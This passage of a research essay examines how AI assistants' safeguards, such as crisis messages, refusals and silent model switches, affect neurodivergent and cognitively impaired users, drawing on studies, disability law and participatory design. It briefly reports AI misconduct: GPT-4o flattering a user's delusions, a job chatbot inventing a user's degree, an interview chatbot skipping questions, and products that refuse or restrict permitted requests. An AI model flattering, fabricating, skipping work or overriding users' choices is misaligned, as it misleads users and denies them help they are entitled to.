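The announcement's two main reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered the warmth and support for creative work its users had asked for. The 0.1% probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. The announcement did not mention flattery or safety. OpenAI had raised both earlier, when it set out to make GPT-5 less sycophantic and, as Wu notes, listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among its improvements over GPT-4o. These concerns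 explain why the replacement behaved differently, and they may also have influenced the retirement.

Many users believed OpenAI had dropped the product because people had become too attached to it. That would be closer to paternalism than dropping a product because it is unpopular, which is not paternalistic. Duchesne told Forbes that it would be wrong for OpenAI to tell users who had already found what worked for them, "I know what's best for you."

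Users complained about more than losing a model they were attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts. It also quotes people whose work had depended on the model and one who wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". Wu used an AI model to classify 57,419 posts with the hashtag. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision.

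Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer models had really become colder. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and two later models, five times each, and had an AI judge score the replies out of ten. Empathy barely differed, averaging 8.7 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for GPT-5-mini. Recognition of crises improved from 8.4 to 9.2, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3. The biggest gap came in a conversation with a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

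If that is right, OpenAI had a good reason to move some conversations away from GPT-4o. But the scoring tool belongs to Michael Keeman's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human experts. The test also used the version of GPT-4o available to software developers, which may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. Users may still have noticed a real change, since a judge that scores every model near nine for empathy could easily miss a difference in manner that matters to someone who talks to the assistant every day.

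### Different conditions, different costs

The same interruption may affect people differently depending on what they use an assistant for. In *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to analyse about 38,000 social media posts that mentioned both an assistant and a mental health or neurodevelopmental condition. Posts about ADHD and autism were clearly favourable, averaging 0.72 and 0.56 on a scale where anything above zero is positive. Posts about schizophrenia averaged −0.57 and often described psychological harm.

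People who mentioned ADHD mostly wrote about practical help. Posts about autism stood out for emphasizing identity, freedom from bias and autonomy, while posts about anxiety more often described dependence. An autistic user might therefore take a model switch or a refusal as an insult to their judgement, and an anxious user who keeps asking for reassurance might benefit from being told to stop.

Li and colleagues conclude that assistants should be designed for specific conditions, but their data can't support a separate safeguard for each diagnosis because they did not study how people reacted to safeguards. They also relied on what people said about themselves online, and news about chatbot delusions may have influenced what people wrote about schizophrenia. Overlap between conditions is a larger practical problem. In the GPT-4o survey, respondents with any condition listed 2.9 on average,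 so a designer would often have to decide which of someone's diagnoses should determine how the assistant treats them.

### Whether interruptions save lives

Most people would accept a lot of annoyance from crisis messages, refusals and model switches if these measures prevented suicides. The evidence that they do is indirect, and no trial of them in an AI assistant seems to have been published.

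Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who call. However, few people call when a search engine shows them the number. Nepal and colleagues add that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. In the follow-up to the GPT-4o survey, only 3% said that the newer safeguards had led them to reach out to other people, though this group had strong reasons to understate the effect.

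The closest thing to a success was on the social network Tumblr, where researchers offered a short self-help exercise to people who searched for terms related to self-harm or suicide. Ajmani and colleagues report that the exercise reduced self-hatred. Users hadn't asked for this interruption either, but it gave them something to do immediately instead of sending them elsewhere.

ChatGPT's unsafe replies fell by up to 80% after OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. That reduction is worth having, but the figure doesn't measure how the safer replies affected the people who received them.

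If seeing a helpline number led even one in a thousand of the roughly 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent to ChatGPT each week to call, that would be 1,200 calls a week. This is a good reason to keep showing the helpline number despite weak evidence that it helps, particularly alongside an answer. It is a much weaker reason to switch models without telling the user. OpenAI says it switches because the second model handles such conversations better, but that model would presumably handle them just as well if the user knew about the switch.

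## Who should speak when users disagree or cannot judge a safeguard

OpenAI's users would disagree about whether secret model switching is acceptable. The 11 autistic adults who discussed cautious advice with Wohn and colleagues also disagreed with one another, but all of them could explain their views. Other users have trouble understanding what a safeguard does or putting an objection into words. The closest evidence about these users comes from older people with cognitive impairment, whose relatives and doctors often speak for them.

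### Safeguards for people with cognitive impairment

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people aged 60 or over used AI products for health and companionship. These products were more specialised than ChatGPT. They answered medical questions, trained memory through conversation, managed health data or kept people company. Impairment was mild in 22 of the users, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 users directly. For the other 14, they relied on doctors and relatives as proxies (people who speak or decide in a user's place).

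The products shaped what people could do in five ways:

- **Limiting the AI's answers.** A man asked whether his dizziness was serious. The product replied that there could be many causes and that he should contact a doctor.
- **Involving another person.** A 60-year-old man tried to change the time of a reminder, but the product refused without a scan of a second person's face.
- **Keeping the user thinking.** When a man forgot where he had put his medicine, the product asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered.
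- **Limiting the relationship.** Some products interrupted long conversations. A man whose doctor thought he chatted with AI too much joked that his new chatbot "will actually push me away".
- **Disclosing risks and sharing control.** One man knew that his product was recording him, so "I don't dare to say everything". A woman's son had chosen some of her settings.

Meng and colleagues regard the third as a way of keeping people involved in their own decisions, and the other four as protection.

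Almost all the users with mild impairment, and many of those with moderate impairment, found some of these safeguards a burden. The man with the dizziness trusted the product more because it didn't pretend to know the answer, but he objected when it told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult," he said, "and I should have my own dignity." Even the questions meant to keep people thinking could be too much. The man who had needed a second face for his reminder described how it felt when he was tired and the product still took him through everything step by step. "This kind of care makes me suffocate," he said.

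The doctors and relatives mostly valued the controls. One doctor liked human involvement because "at least doctors are accountable". Another wanted chatbots to push users away, fearing that AI would weaken already fragile relationships. These concerns are reasonable, but the people who value a control aren't always the ones who are inconvenienced by it. A doctor who may be blamed for a bad decision has a reason to want a second person's approval, but the patient has to find that person every time.

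### Why the complaints faded

Complaints became rarer as impairment grew. A relative of a severely impaired woman said, "She just does whatever she's told." Meng and colleagues suggest that such users may have lost the ability to notice or contest a restriction, but they consider other explanations equally plausible. People with severe impairment used the products less often and for simpler tasks. They may also have got used to the products, and carers often did the difficult steps for them. The best evidence of real acceptance came from a man with moderate impairment, who said he would once have been quite angry about getting so little information, but he could feel his mind slowing down and now found the amount "just right for me".

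These explanations are hard to tell apart because proxies spoke for all 11 people with severe impairment. The researchers also limited proxies to reporting what they had observed, and removed or reworded claims about what users felt. That was a sensible precaution, but it left almost no way for the results to include a severely impaired user's complaint. Nine of the 12 people with moderate impairment spoke for themselves, and many in that group still complained. Complaints therefore fell most sharply in the group where no users spoke for themselves.

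The study is also limited because it compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they declined. Going by the list of participants, six of the 14 proxies were doctors, who saw patients mainly in clinics and may have missed what happened at home.

Still, the study gives a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as approval. Meng and colleagues warn that the more a design suppresses what users do for themselves, the better carers may rate it. A company that only counted complaints could conclude that its strictest safeguard was ideal for the people least able to object.

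This lesson applies only in part to neurodivergent adults. Most advocates use "neurodivergence" to mean lifelong differences, which excludes dementia because it involves losing abilities a person once had. Someone with dementia has usually spent decades expressing preferences, which relatives can use as a guide. An autistic adult who has never had a reliable way to communicate may have left much less of a record. An autistic adult who can explain what they want today has no reason to expect that ability to fade. However, silence is hard to interpret in both groups. An exhausted autistic user who ignores a crisis message may have accepted it, stopped reading such messages, or given up on getting an answer.

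### Supported decision-making

The product with the face scan had a relative make a decision about the man's reminder. Supported decision-making means helping the person understand the decision and make it themselves. The product could have explained what might go wrong if the man changed the time, offered to contact someone he trusted for advice, and then let him change the reminder.

The main legal basis for this idea is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It guarantees disabled people equal legal capacity, which is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a contract or refusing treatment. Governments must provide any support people need to exercise their legal capacity. Legal capacity differs from mental capacity, which is skill at making decisions and varies with the person and the circumstances.

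In the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014), the body that monitors the treaty interprets Article 12 very strictly. It says that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity, and it rejects three common grounds for doing so:

- the person has a particular diagnosis,
- the person has made a choice that others think will turn out badly, or
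- the person cannot understand or weigh the relevant information.

The last of these looks the fairest and is close to what a soft paternalist would ask. But the Committee objects that authorities apply the test in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that nobody can reliably assess how another person's mind works.

Support can include help from a trusted friend or other disabled people, information in a form the person understands, or a statement of wishes written in advance. The person may refuse support or end it at any time. If nobody can work out what someone wants despite significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", not on what they think is best for the person. The Committee also wants protection against pressure from supporters, but this must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes", the legal expression of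 the dignity of risk.

The Committee wants governments to abolish substitute decision-making. It originally described this as a system that removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision, that can impose a decision-maker against the person's will, and that relies on the person's supposed best interests. A later correction replaced "and" with "or", so any one of these features is now enough. Even a proxy the person freely chose would apparently count as a substitute if the proxy decided based on the person's best interests.

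Article 12 binds governments and mainly concerns acts with legal effect, so it doesn't directly regulate a reminder or a crisis message, but it is still a useful standard for judging safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Contact resembles advance planning, because users choose the contact and can remove them. The face scan resembles substituted decision-making, because the man needed someone else's approval to make the change. An assistant that refused to make a bank transfer until a relative agreed would be much closer to what the treaty covers, and the Committee expects governments to stop private parties from interfering with legal capacity.

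### Whether some substitution is unavoidable

Many clinicians think the Committee has gone too far. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum (2016), in *Protecting the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, points out that under its approach, relatives could no longer manage the money of someone with dementia, or stop someone in a manic phase from spending their life savings. Doctors would have to respect a delirious patient's refusal of life-saving treatment for pneumonia. The World Psychiatric Association has asked the Committee to reconsider.

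Scholten and Gather (2018), in *Adverse consequences of article 12 of the UN Convention*, argue that a ban on substitution would hurt the people it is meant to free. They identify six harms:

- It would damage people's well-being when they refuse treatment they need.
- It would damage their autonomy, because a wish formed during psychosis may wreck the life they want to lead.
- It would make pressure from supporters harder to detect, because a decision that the supporter had really made would officially be the person's own.
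- It would leave the person with sole responsibility for a decision that others had shaped.
- It would remove the obvious way of working out who needs support.
- It would undermine advance planning, because a person's current wishes would override earlier instructions just when those instructions mattered.

The third harm resembles the problem with facilitated communication, where a helper's words can pass for the disabled person's.

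Scholten and Gather would still let someone else decide for a patient, but only as a last resort. Doctors would first try to improve the patient's ability to decide, for example by using plain language, finding a calm room or reducing sedatives. They would then test whether the patient could make this particular decision now. If not, a proxy would follow the patient's earlier instructions or, failing that, try to choose what the patient would have chosen.

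Proxies are not very good at predicting what someone would want. Scholten and Gather cite research in which proxies correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only about 68% of the time, and a study in which 83% of patients later approved of treatment that had gone against their wishes while they were unable to decide. Both figures come from medicine, so they don't show how well a relative would predict someone's reaction to a crisis message, but designers have no good reason to expect relatives to do much better there.

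Lawyers have also raised objections, and *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* (Finnerty and Laing, 2022) reviews them. The Essex Autonomy Project, a British research group, notes that the treaty does not explicitly require governments to abolish substitution, and that Article 12 protects a person's "rights, will and preferences", which can conflict because a person's preferences may go against their rights. The legal scholar Mary Donnelly argues that some people will be unable to make an autonomous decision however much support they get. But Appelbaum concedes that the drafters probably intended the Committee's interpretation.

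Governments have mostly sided with the critics in practice. *Article 12 CRPD* (Series and Nilsson, 2018) reported that no country had completely abolished substitute decision-making. In 2025, the Committee was still telling governments to abolish guardianship, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025). Some guidance now avoids choosing between supported and substituted decisions. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) reports that the British Medical Association and an Australian Royal Commission both reject a strict division between the two.

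#### What this means for an assistant

An assistant faces a smaller version of this dispute whenever it decides whether to take a user's word. The Committee's doubts about judging other people's minds apply more strongly to an assistant than to a hospital, because doctors can use a structured interview on which trained assessors largely agree, while an assistant may have only a six-word message. For the user who wrote "I can't do this any more", those doubts favour asking what the message means, setting out the options plainly and accepting the answer. The critics' argument is stronger for someone with a delusion like Jacob Irwin's.

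An instruction written in advance might satisfy both sides. A user who is well could tell an assistant that if they later mention going two nights without sleep, it should stop discussing grand discoveries with them and alert a named friend. This would not be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, because the user has consented. But the instruction is useless if the user can cancel it on the second night. Scholten and Gather think the Committee would let the user cancel it, because the Committee seems to limit advance instructions to people who can't communicate at all. The Committee also says that people should decide when their advance instructions take effect, which suggests that such instructions could apply more widely. A company could let users choose whether cancelling takes effect immediately or after a day.

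### Who was missing when Article 12 was written

Disabled people's organisations had an unusually large part in drafting the Convention, but they did not represent everyone equally. According to Series and Nilsson, people with dementia had little presence in the negotiations on Article 12, although they may be the main group it affects in industrialised countries. The organisations also agreed to argue in private and present a single position to governments, so some members had to set aside their own views. Some people who have used psychiatric services have since said that the result did not reflect their views.

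Appelbaum complains that the "most radical elements" of the movement prevailed because clinicians and more moderate groups contributed too little. Clinicians had another chance later, when the Committee invited comments on its draft interpretation, but *Promoting human rights in mental healthcare* (2023) reports that no representative psychiatric organisation sent any, with one possible exception. The European Network of (Ex-)Users and Survivors of Psychiatry (ENUSP, 2019) accused a leading psychiatric journal of leaving out its members' perspectives when the journal discussed the treaty.

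Even a well-run consultation may not produce the result the Committee wants. In 2023, according to the International Disability Alliance, the Committee acknowledged that disability organisations had been closely involved in Austria's new law on protecting adults, but criticised the law for keeping significant elements of substituted decision-making. The organisations may have accepted the compromise or lost the argument. Either way, a government or company can meet its duty to consult and still have to choose between what the people it consulted want and a principle meant to protect them.

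### The dispute over who represents autistic people

Much of the evidence about autistic people and assistants comes from people who write confidently online. Duchesne and Xu recruited for their GPT-4o survey through a hashtag campaign, and Ma and colleagues studied public posts. Autism research has a similar bias. Pitney's *Defining Profound Autism* (2026) quotes a research team that found most recent studies had focused on autistic people with strong language and cognitive abilities. Similarly, one interviewee told David Celiberti, a behaviour analyst, that only 11% of the clinical research in a US database included autistic people with intellectual disabilities. That figure needs checking because the interview appeared on an advocacy site.

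Some parents think autistic self-advocates make this problem worse. Amy Lutz, the historian who criticised assisted spelling, has a son who used to hit himself compulsively. According to Learning Disability Today, she argues that the "strongest" autistic people monopolise public debate at the expense of the "weakest", and that full representation must include the parents of people who cannot speak for themselves. A disabled writer on the website of Catalight, a service provider, similarly argues that "nothing about us without us" covers only people with similar experiences of disability, and that the experience of an autistic person with a PhD may not be close to that of someone with a profound intellectual disability.

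The argument can go too far. James Terminello, a parent whom Pitney quotes, wrote that people who can argue against such research are not autistic "on a scale that I care to recognize". On that view, being able to object disqualifies a person from objecting for anyone else, so only parents can speak.

The Transmitter's *Weaponized heterogeneity only harms the most vulnerable autistic people* replies that some people who appear to have an intellectual disability may only lack an effective way to communicate. It cites the sociologist Jason Arday, who became a professor at Cambridge, as someone whose potential others could easily have missed. His exceptional career shows that low expectations can be badly wrong, but one case can't show how often they are. Some nonspeaking people also take part in the debate themselves, including Pooley (2026), a self-advocate who calls in *The Power of Presuming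 Competence* for everyone to have access to communication. So a company shouldn't assume that a nonspeaking user needs a proxy, but if a helper assists with the spelling, it first has to establish whose words they are.

The size of the group in dispute depends on who defines it. In 2021 a commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need lifelong, round-the-clock care, and researchers then applied it in very different ways. The Day's *Rift over 'profound autism' reveals a community's deeper divide* cites an analysis that put nearly 27% of about 20,000 autistic eight-year-olds in this category. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports a lower figure under a stricter definition that also considers everyday skills.

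The people who should speak about an assistant's safeguard are those who use the assistant, or would if it were easier to use, so nobody has to represent the whole autism spectrum. They include autistic office workers, parents, and adults with intellectual disabilities who talk to the assistant by voice and may believe everything it tells them. A father who asks how to stop his adult son from hitting himself may get a crisis message meant for someone else. He can describe that failure with authority, but he can't infer from it how the same message affects an autistic woman asking about her job.

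### Whom a company could ask

Autistic self-advocates can describe false alarms from experience, so they are the obvious people to ask about them. A company that asks only them will miss people who don't join organisations, and most of those who need a lot of help to take part. It may also assume that everyone agrees with an organisation's official position, as governments could have done with Article 12.

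Relatives see things that users don't report, such as someone abandoning an assistant after a confusing warning. But they have their own worries and workload, and may prefer a safeguard because it reassures them. The restriction Meng and colleagues placed on proxies is a good model. A company can ask a mother what her son did when the message appeared, but not whether she thinks he liked it. It should also report relatives' and doctors' accounts separately, since the two groups see the person in different settings.

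A mixed panel lets each side hear what the other has left out. The discussion may also be calmer than arguments on social media suggest. The autistic adults in a small set of interviews in The Transmitter were impatient with arguments over terminology, and one said, "Let's get to the services". But the most fluent members could dominate, or the panel could settle on a compromise that suits nobody. For example, a message halfway between blunt and gentle could confuse someone who takes words literally and still upset someone who wanted reassurance.

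Sampling by support need would mean recruiting set numbers of people who need little, moderate and extensive help, then reporting each group's answers separately. This is how Meng and colleagues found that people with mild impairment objected most. But someone has to measure support needs, and the changing definitions of profound autism show how much that measurement depends on the criteria. Needs also vary with the task and the time of day, so an autistic adult who needs no help during the day may need some late at night. If a company can't interview people in one group, it still has to rely on proxies for them.

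Sampling by support need is probably the best starting point, because it at least shows who is missing. The company could offer everyone help answering for themselves, and turn to relatives' observations only when that fails.

Many disagreements don't need a representative to settle them. If some autistic users want blunt crisis messages and others want gentle ones, the company can offer both and let each person choose. Representation matters most for the default, because people get the default when they can't find the setting or don't know it exists. Those people are often the hardest to recruit, so their reactions to a default should count for more than those of confident users who will change it.

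## What participatory design projects have done and changed

A company can recruit a well-balanced group of users and still ignore what they say. The usual way to judge whether participants have real influence comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who developed it, had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. She had seen officials claim residents' support for plans the residents had barely shaped.

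### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight ways of involving people, from the least power to the most:

1. Manipulation: officials put people on a committee to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat the participants as the problem.
3. Informing: officials explain the plan but don't ask for a reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions but don't promise to use them.
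5. Placation: a few people get seats or may advise, but officials still decide.
6. Partnership: people negotiate with officials and share decisions.
7. Delegated power: people hold most of the votes.
8. Citizen control: people run the programme.

Arnstein calls the first two non-participation and the next three tokenism. Only the last three count as citizen power.

A case from Pennsylvania illustrates the term "therapy". A hospital doctor told a father to take his baby home and feed it sugar water, and the baby died. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child care classes. A company would do something similar if it answered complaints about false alarms with tips for managing stress.

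Consultation can still improve a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed lessons in how to spend money. The residents explained that these shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up new sources of credit instead. But people can only ask for what they know is possible. Poor mothers who answered surveys kept requesting playgrounds, and Arnstein suspects the mothers would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option. Autistic users who compare two wordings of a crisis message may likewise not realise they could ask for no message at all.

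Arnstein admits that neither officials nor residents agree among themselves, and that the ladder might need 150 rungs to describe a real programme. The ladder also ranks participants' power rather than results, so a group with full control could still design a safeguard that misses emergencies. A fuller test of a project therefore covers who set the question, who got paid, who could change or veto the result, and what changed.

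### A healthcare toolkit made with autistic adults

The Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education (AASPIRE) does well on most of this test. Since 2006 it has brought together academics, autistic adults, relatives and service providers, mainly in the United States, to study subjects that matter to autistic adults. Its best-known product is an online healthcare toolkit that gives autistic patients checklists, worksheets and a personalised report on the adjustments they need, such as getting a clinic's questions in writing. The toolkit also gives doctors information about autism, referrals and the law.

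Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues, in *AASPIRE Practice-Based Guidelines for the Inclusion of Autistic Adults in Research*, explain how the partnership works. They based the guidelines on 12 years of records from AASPIRE and two related projects, including notes from 119 meetings, and seven of the ten authors are autistic. Their main rules are to

- agree at the start how much say each partner will have,
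- write down everyone's role,
- reach decisions by a structured method, such as having each person show their level of support with one to five fingers,
- send material in advance, and offer several ways to take part, and
- pay partners fairly.

AASPIRE began meeting by text chat in 2007. This made it easier for autistic partners to contribute and gave the other members some experience of communicating in a way that didn't come naturally to them. The team also changed its research materials in response to partners' comments and logged the changes. Dora Raymaker, an autistic adult, has been one of the partnership's two directors since it was founded, first as its community lead and later as an academic.

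Not every project needs to share this much power. When some of the same researchers studied pregnancy among autistic women and women with intellectual disabilities, they used an advisory board that commented at six points and was less involved in decisions. Nicolaidis and colleagues consider this legitimate if everyone knows the arrangement. One of their partners had been angry to discover that another project, advertised as a partnership of equals, gave community members no decision-making power. She thought she would have minded less if the researchers had been honest from the start.

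AASPIRE picks its partners for what they know. It has made a special effort to find people who live in group homes or have high support needs, but it doesn't look for a representative sample, just as academic partners aren't picked at random. A company can use this approach to choose the small number of people who help run the work, but sampling by support need is better suited to choosing the larger group it surveys or tests.

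Early grant reviewers doubted that autistic adults could be research partners at all. After AASPIRE showed that they could, reviewers often assumed that partners able to take part were not "truly disabled". Nicolaidis and colleagues have also heard autism researchers blame disagreements on their partners' supposed inflexibility, whereas researchers who work with other marginalised groups would have asked whether they themselves were sharing enough power.

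#### Whether the toolkit helped

AASPIRE's evaluation of the toolkit involved 259 patients and 51 healthcare providers, according to the systematic review *Spread tools*. The evaluation compared patients before and after they used the toolkit. *A realist review of health passports for Autistic adults* reports that patients faced fewer barriers to care afterwards, felt more able to manage their healthcare and were more satisfied with it.

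Fewer barriers to care is a better result than good reviews from users, because it concerns what happened when people tried to see a doctor. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from the attention of being in a study, or from people joining when their healthcare was going unusually badly. The toolkit also has several parts, and it is unclear which helped. A trial that assigned clinics at random would be more convincing. *Health checks for autistic adults* describes a planned trial of this kind, but of regular health checks rather than the toolkit.

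Sharing power did not stop projects from putting the burden on the people they were meant to help. *Acceptability and Implementation of a Primary Care Health Check for Autistic People* cites a review of efforts to improve autistic people's healthcare, which found that most put the burden on autistic people themselves. A patient who brings a report to the clinic still has to prepare it, hand it over and hope that somebody reads it. An AI assistant with a long page of settings for its crisis messages would also put the burden on its users.

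### Objects designed for one child at a time

Starting in 2014, a three-year project in Vienna called OutsideTheBox let autistic children aged six to eight lead the design of technology for themselves. *Thinking OutsideTheBox*, by Frauenberger, Spiel and Makhaeva, describes how they worked with nine children separately, using methods such as drama and making things, to build each child a "smart object". The researchers had decided that the objects should help the children share good experiences, not correct their behaviour.

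One boy liked to tell stories based on films but sometimes got stuck. According to the Austrian research magazine scilog, he ended up with a device that showed him a character, object or setting from the films when he pressed a button, and he got to keep it. Another boy, who drew to calm himself down, got a drawing tablet combined with a projector so that other people could see his pictures straight away.

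The researchers also involved the children in judging the results (Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues, 2019, *Effects of Participatory Evaluation*). This makes sense when only the child knows whether a story has resumed. It wouldn't work for a suicide safeguard, because a user can't tell how many emergencies the safeguard misses in other people.

Each child had a lot of influence over one object but none over what other children received. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't practically build something by hand for each one. But an assistant can adapt to one person far more easily than a team of engineers can, so a similar approach could let an adult work out with the assistant what it should do when they sound distressed.

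### Neurodivergent users who studied themselves

In *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"* (Glazko, Cha and colleagues, 2025), eight neurodivergent researchers in the United States studied their own heavy use of generative AI. Each kept a diary for a month in 2024 about using it to meet their access needs, then answered interview questions. They analysed the material together and combined their experiences into nine invented characters so that nobody could link a diagnosis to a particular author.

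The authors controlled the research from start to finish, which puts it on the top rung of Arnstein's ladder. But they had no power over ChatGPT, the product they wrote about most. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which both sell AI products, helped fund the work, as did a US government agency.

They did have power over the custom chatbot that collected their diaries. Its first version followed standard advice for running diary studies, and after several days one author complained that it was sickly sweet and that using it was like "talking to a horribly bad therapist." The team rewrote its instructions. Most of the authors switched to the new version and preferred it, while one kept using the old one. In this small example, neurodivergent users changed how a chatbot responded to them within days because the people who complained could also edit its instructions.

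When one of the authors told their interview chatbot that the questions were getting repetitive, it thanked the author for their patience and skipped 22 of the 54 questions. A company that used an AI to collect feedback this way could lose the answers of the people who were most annoyed.

#### What they said about being protected

Raine, a student who talks to ChatGPT when feeling low, is the character most directly relevant to safeguards. Friends and advisers at the university may have to report what they hear, and Raine complains that a search engine "automatically assumes you need help. I don't need help." But ChatGPT "just let me vent in peace". The diaries date from 2024, before OpenAI introduced its newer measures for sensitive conversations, so ChatGPT may no longer let users vent in the same way.

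Raine's account is good evidence that unwanted help can stop people from talking, but it doesn't show that Raine was safe, because someone in danger might also say they didn't need help. Raine also remembers every one of ChatGPT's replies as a new insight, which is less reassuring given how the chatbot praised Jacob Irwin's physics.

Glazko and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to decide when and how neurodivergent people use AI, because "they are deciding that for themselves". Their findings about their own AI use complicate this a little. They knew that chatbots make mistakes, but they were more at risk when they were too tired to check. One of them admitted that passing on unchecked information could "make myself look like a clown". The same researcher didn't always feel free to choose, and described using AI in "survival mode" with a class about to start. The group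 describes vulnerability that comes and goes with their energy, and would apparently accept help with it, since they ask for tools that make answers easier to check.

All eight had studied computer science at university, and they acknowledge that they represent a very small part of the neurodivergent population. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2025) covered far more people. It drew on more than 55,000 Reddit posts and comments from communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety, and analysed 1,653 of them. Some Reddit users found ChatGPT's answers too neurotypical and exchanged prompts that worked better.

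None of the researchers on the Reddit study identified as neurodivergent, and the people who wrote the posts had no part in it. The paper cites the population's "vulnerable status" as a reason for care, and the researchers paraphrased posts to protect privacy. Nobody asked the writers whether they were vulnerable or wanted to be in a study. Designers can use the Reddit posts to see how common a complaint might be and the diaries to understand the reasons for it.

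### A chatbot for neurodivergent job-seekers

Mentra, an employment platform with more than 46,000 neurodivergent users, offered them a career chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could see each person's work history, strengths and diagnosis. *Understanding Human-AI Misalignment in LLM-Based Job-Seeking Support for Neurodivergent Users* (Hall, Ma et al., 2025) examines 348 real chatbot conversations with 271 people, about 60% of whom were autistic, and interviews with 15 neurodivergent participants.

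The chatbot falsely credited one user with a degree in graphic design. It also filled cover letters with stock phrases such as "thrives in fast-paced environments", although many of its users try to avoid such workplaces. When people wrote something vague or emotional, it tended to give generic advice without asking what they meant. It had far more information about its users than ChatGPT usually does, including their diagnoses, but used it only superficially.

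Participants who understood AI well could correct the chatbot by giving it precise instructions. Others lacked the confidence to do so, and some blamed themselves. This is a serious problem for any company that relies on complaints to learn whether a safeguard works. A user who gets a crisis message by mistake might assume they sounded unstable and not report it. Reading real conversations can reveal such mistakes, and interviewing users can then show why they didn't report them.

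The platform was built for neurodivergent people, but Hall and colleagues consulted them about a chatbot that already existed. The researchers recommend that the chatbot show which parts of a user's profile it relied on, let the user approve or correct its interpretation, and help people with unclear goals put them into words. These recommendations are sensible, but the study didn't test whether they would help.

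### Two earlier attempts to influence AI models

In 2023, two larger projects asked people what they thought of the models themselves. At Google, Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups with 56 disabled people, who tried out a chatbot and discussed its answers. Participants saw little open hostility but many subtler stereotypes, such as the assumption that disabled people lead sad lives or all use wheelchairs. The focus groups were a form of consultation, but they found problems that a filter for offensive words would miss.

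In the other project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for an AI model. They chose the sample to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by disability. Some participants must have been disabled, but a sample like this can't show whether disabled people wanted something different. It would also include very few autistic adults.

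Even so, one principle from the vote was that a model should be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. A research model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's. Anthropic then added a principle about disability to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024. Few exercises of this kind have changed a commercial assistant. But Anthropic chose which ideas to adopt, and its staff wrote the new constitution that followed in 2026. The instruction to be understanding is also very general, and could justify either a crisis message or a plain answer.

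### Who has shaped a safeguard

All of these projects concern tools, objects or a model's general behaviour. No published project seems to have given neurodivergent people a say in when an assistant shows a crisis message, refuses a request or switches models, though companies may do such work without publishing it.

The closest AI research addresses related questions. In *Reimagining Support*, Carik, Izaac and colleagues (2025) asked autistic people how AI should help with negative self-talk, which often appears in conversations that set off safeguards. In *Lost in Translation*, Feng, Ara and colleagues (2026) had autistic co-authors and treated participants as co-producers, but they studied how autistic and non-autistic people write and read job advertisements.

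Gupta and Buryi wrote a rule, which they call a "non-conformity safeguard", that tells a model not to recommend masking. They derived it from published research on masking, including interviews and questionnaires with autistic people, so autistic people influenced the rule only indirectly.

#### A crisis plan adapted with autistic adults

The best example comes from outside AI. A suicide safety plan is a list that someone prepares to use in a crisis. The standard version has six parts: warning signs, ways to cope alone, people and places that help, friends or relatives to ask, professionals to contact, and steps to make the surroundings safer. It reduces self-harm and suicidal behaviour among non-autistic people, but nobody had tested a version for autistic adults.

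A British team held focus groups with 15 autistic adults, five relatives and ten service providers, according to *Health economic evaluation of Autism Adapted Safety Plans*. The project made several changes to the plan:

- It clarified the template to suit the way autistic people think and communicate.
- It replaced the phrase "reasons for living" with "what is important to me".
- It added an optional pack with pictures, scales and help with identifying emotions.
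- It let people complete the plan with someone they trusted, over several sessions if necessary.

Autistic people also helped design the training for the staff who supported them. The new phrase is a good example of what a focus group can contribute. Someone who takes words literally might struggle to name a reason for being alive, and feel worse for failing, but could easily say that their cat or garden was important to them.

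*Feasibility and acceptability of autism adapted safety plans* (Rodgers, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) then reported a small randomised trial with 49 autistic adults who had reported self-harm or suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the previous six months. Twenty-five were offered the adapted plan in addition to their usual care, and the other 24 had usual care alone. Retention was about 95% at six months, which is impressive for a trial with people in such difficulty.

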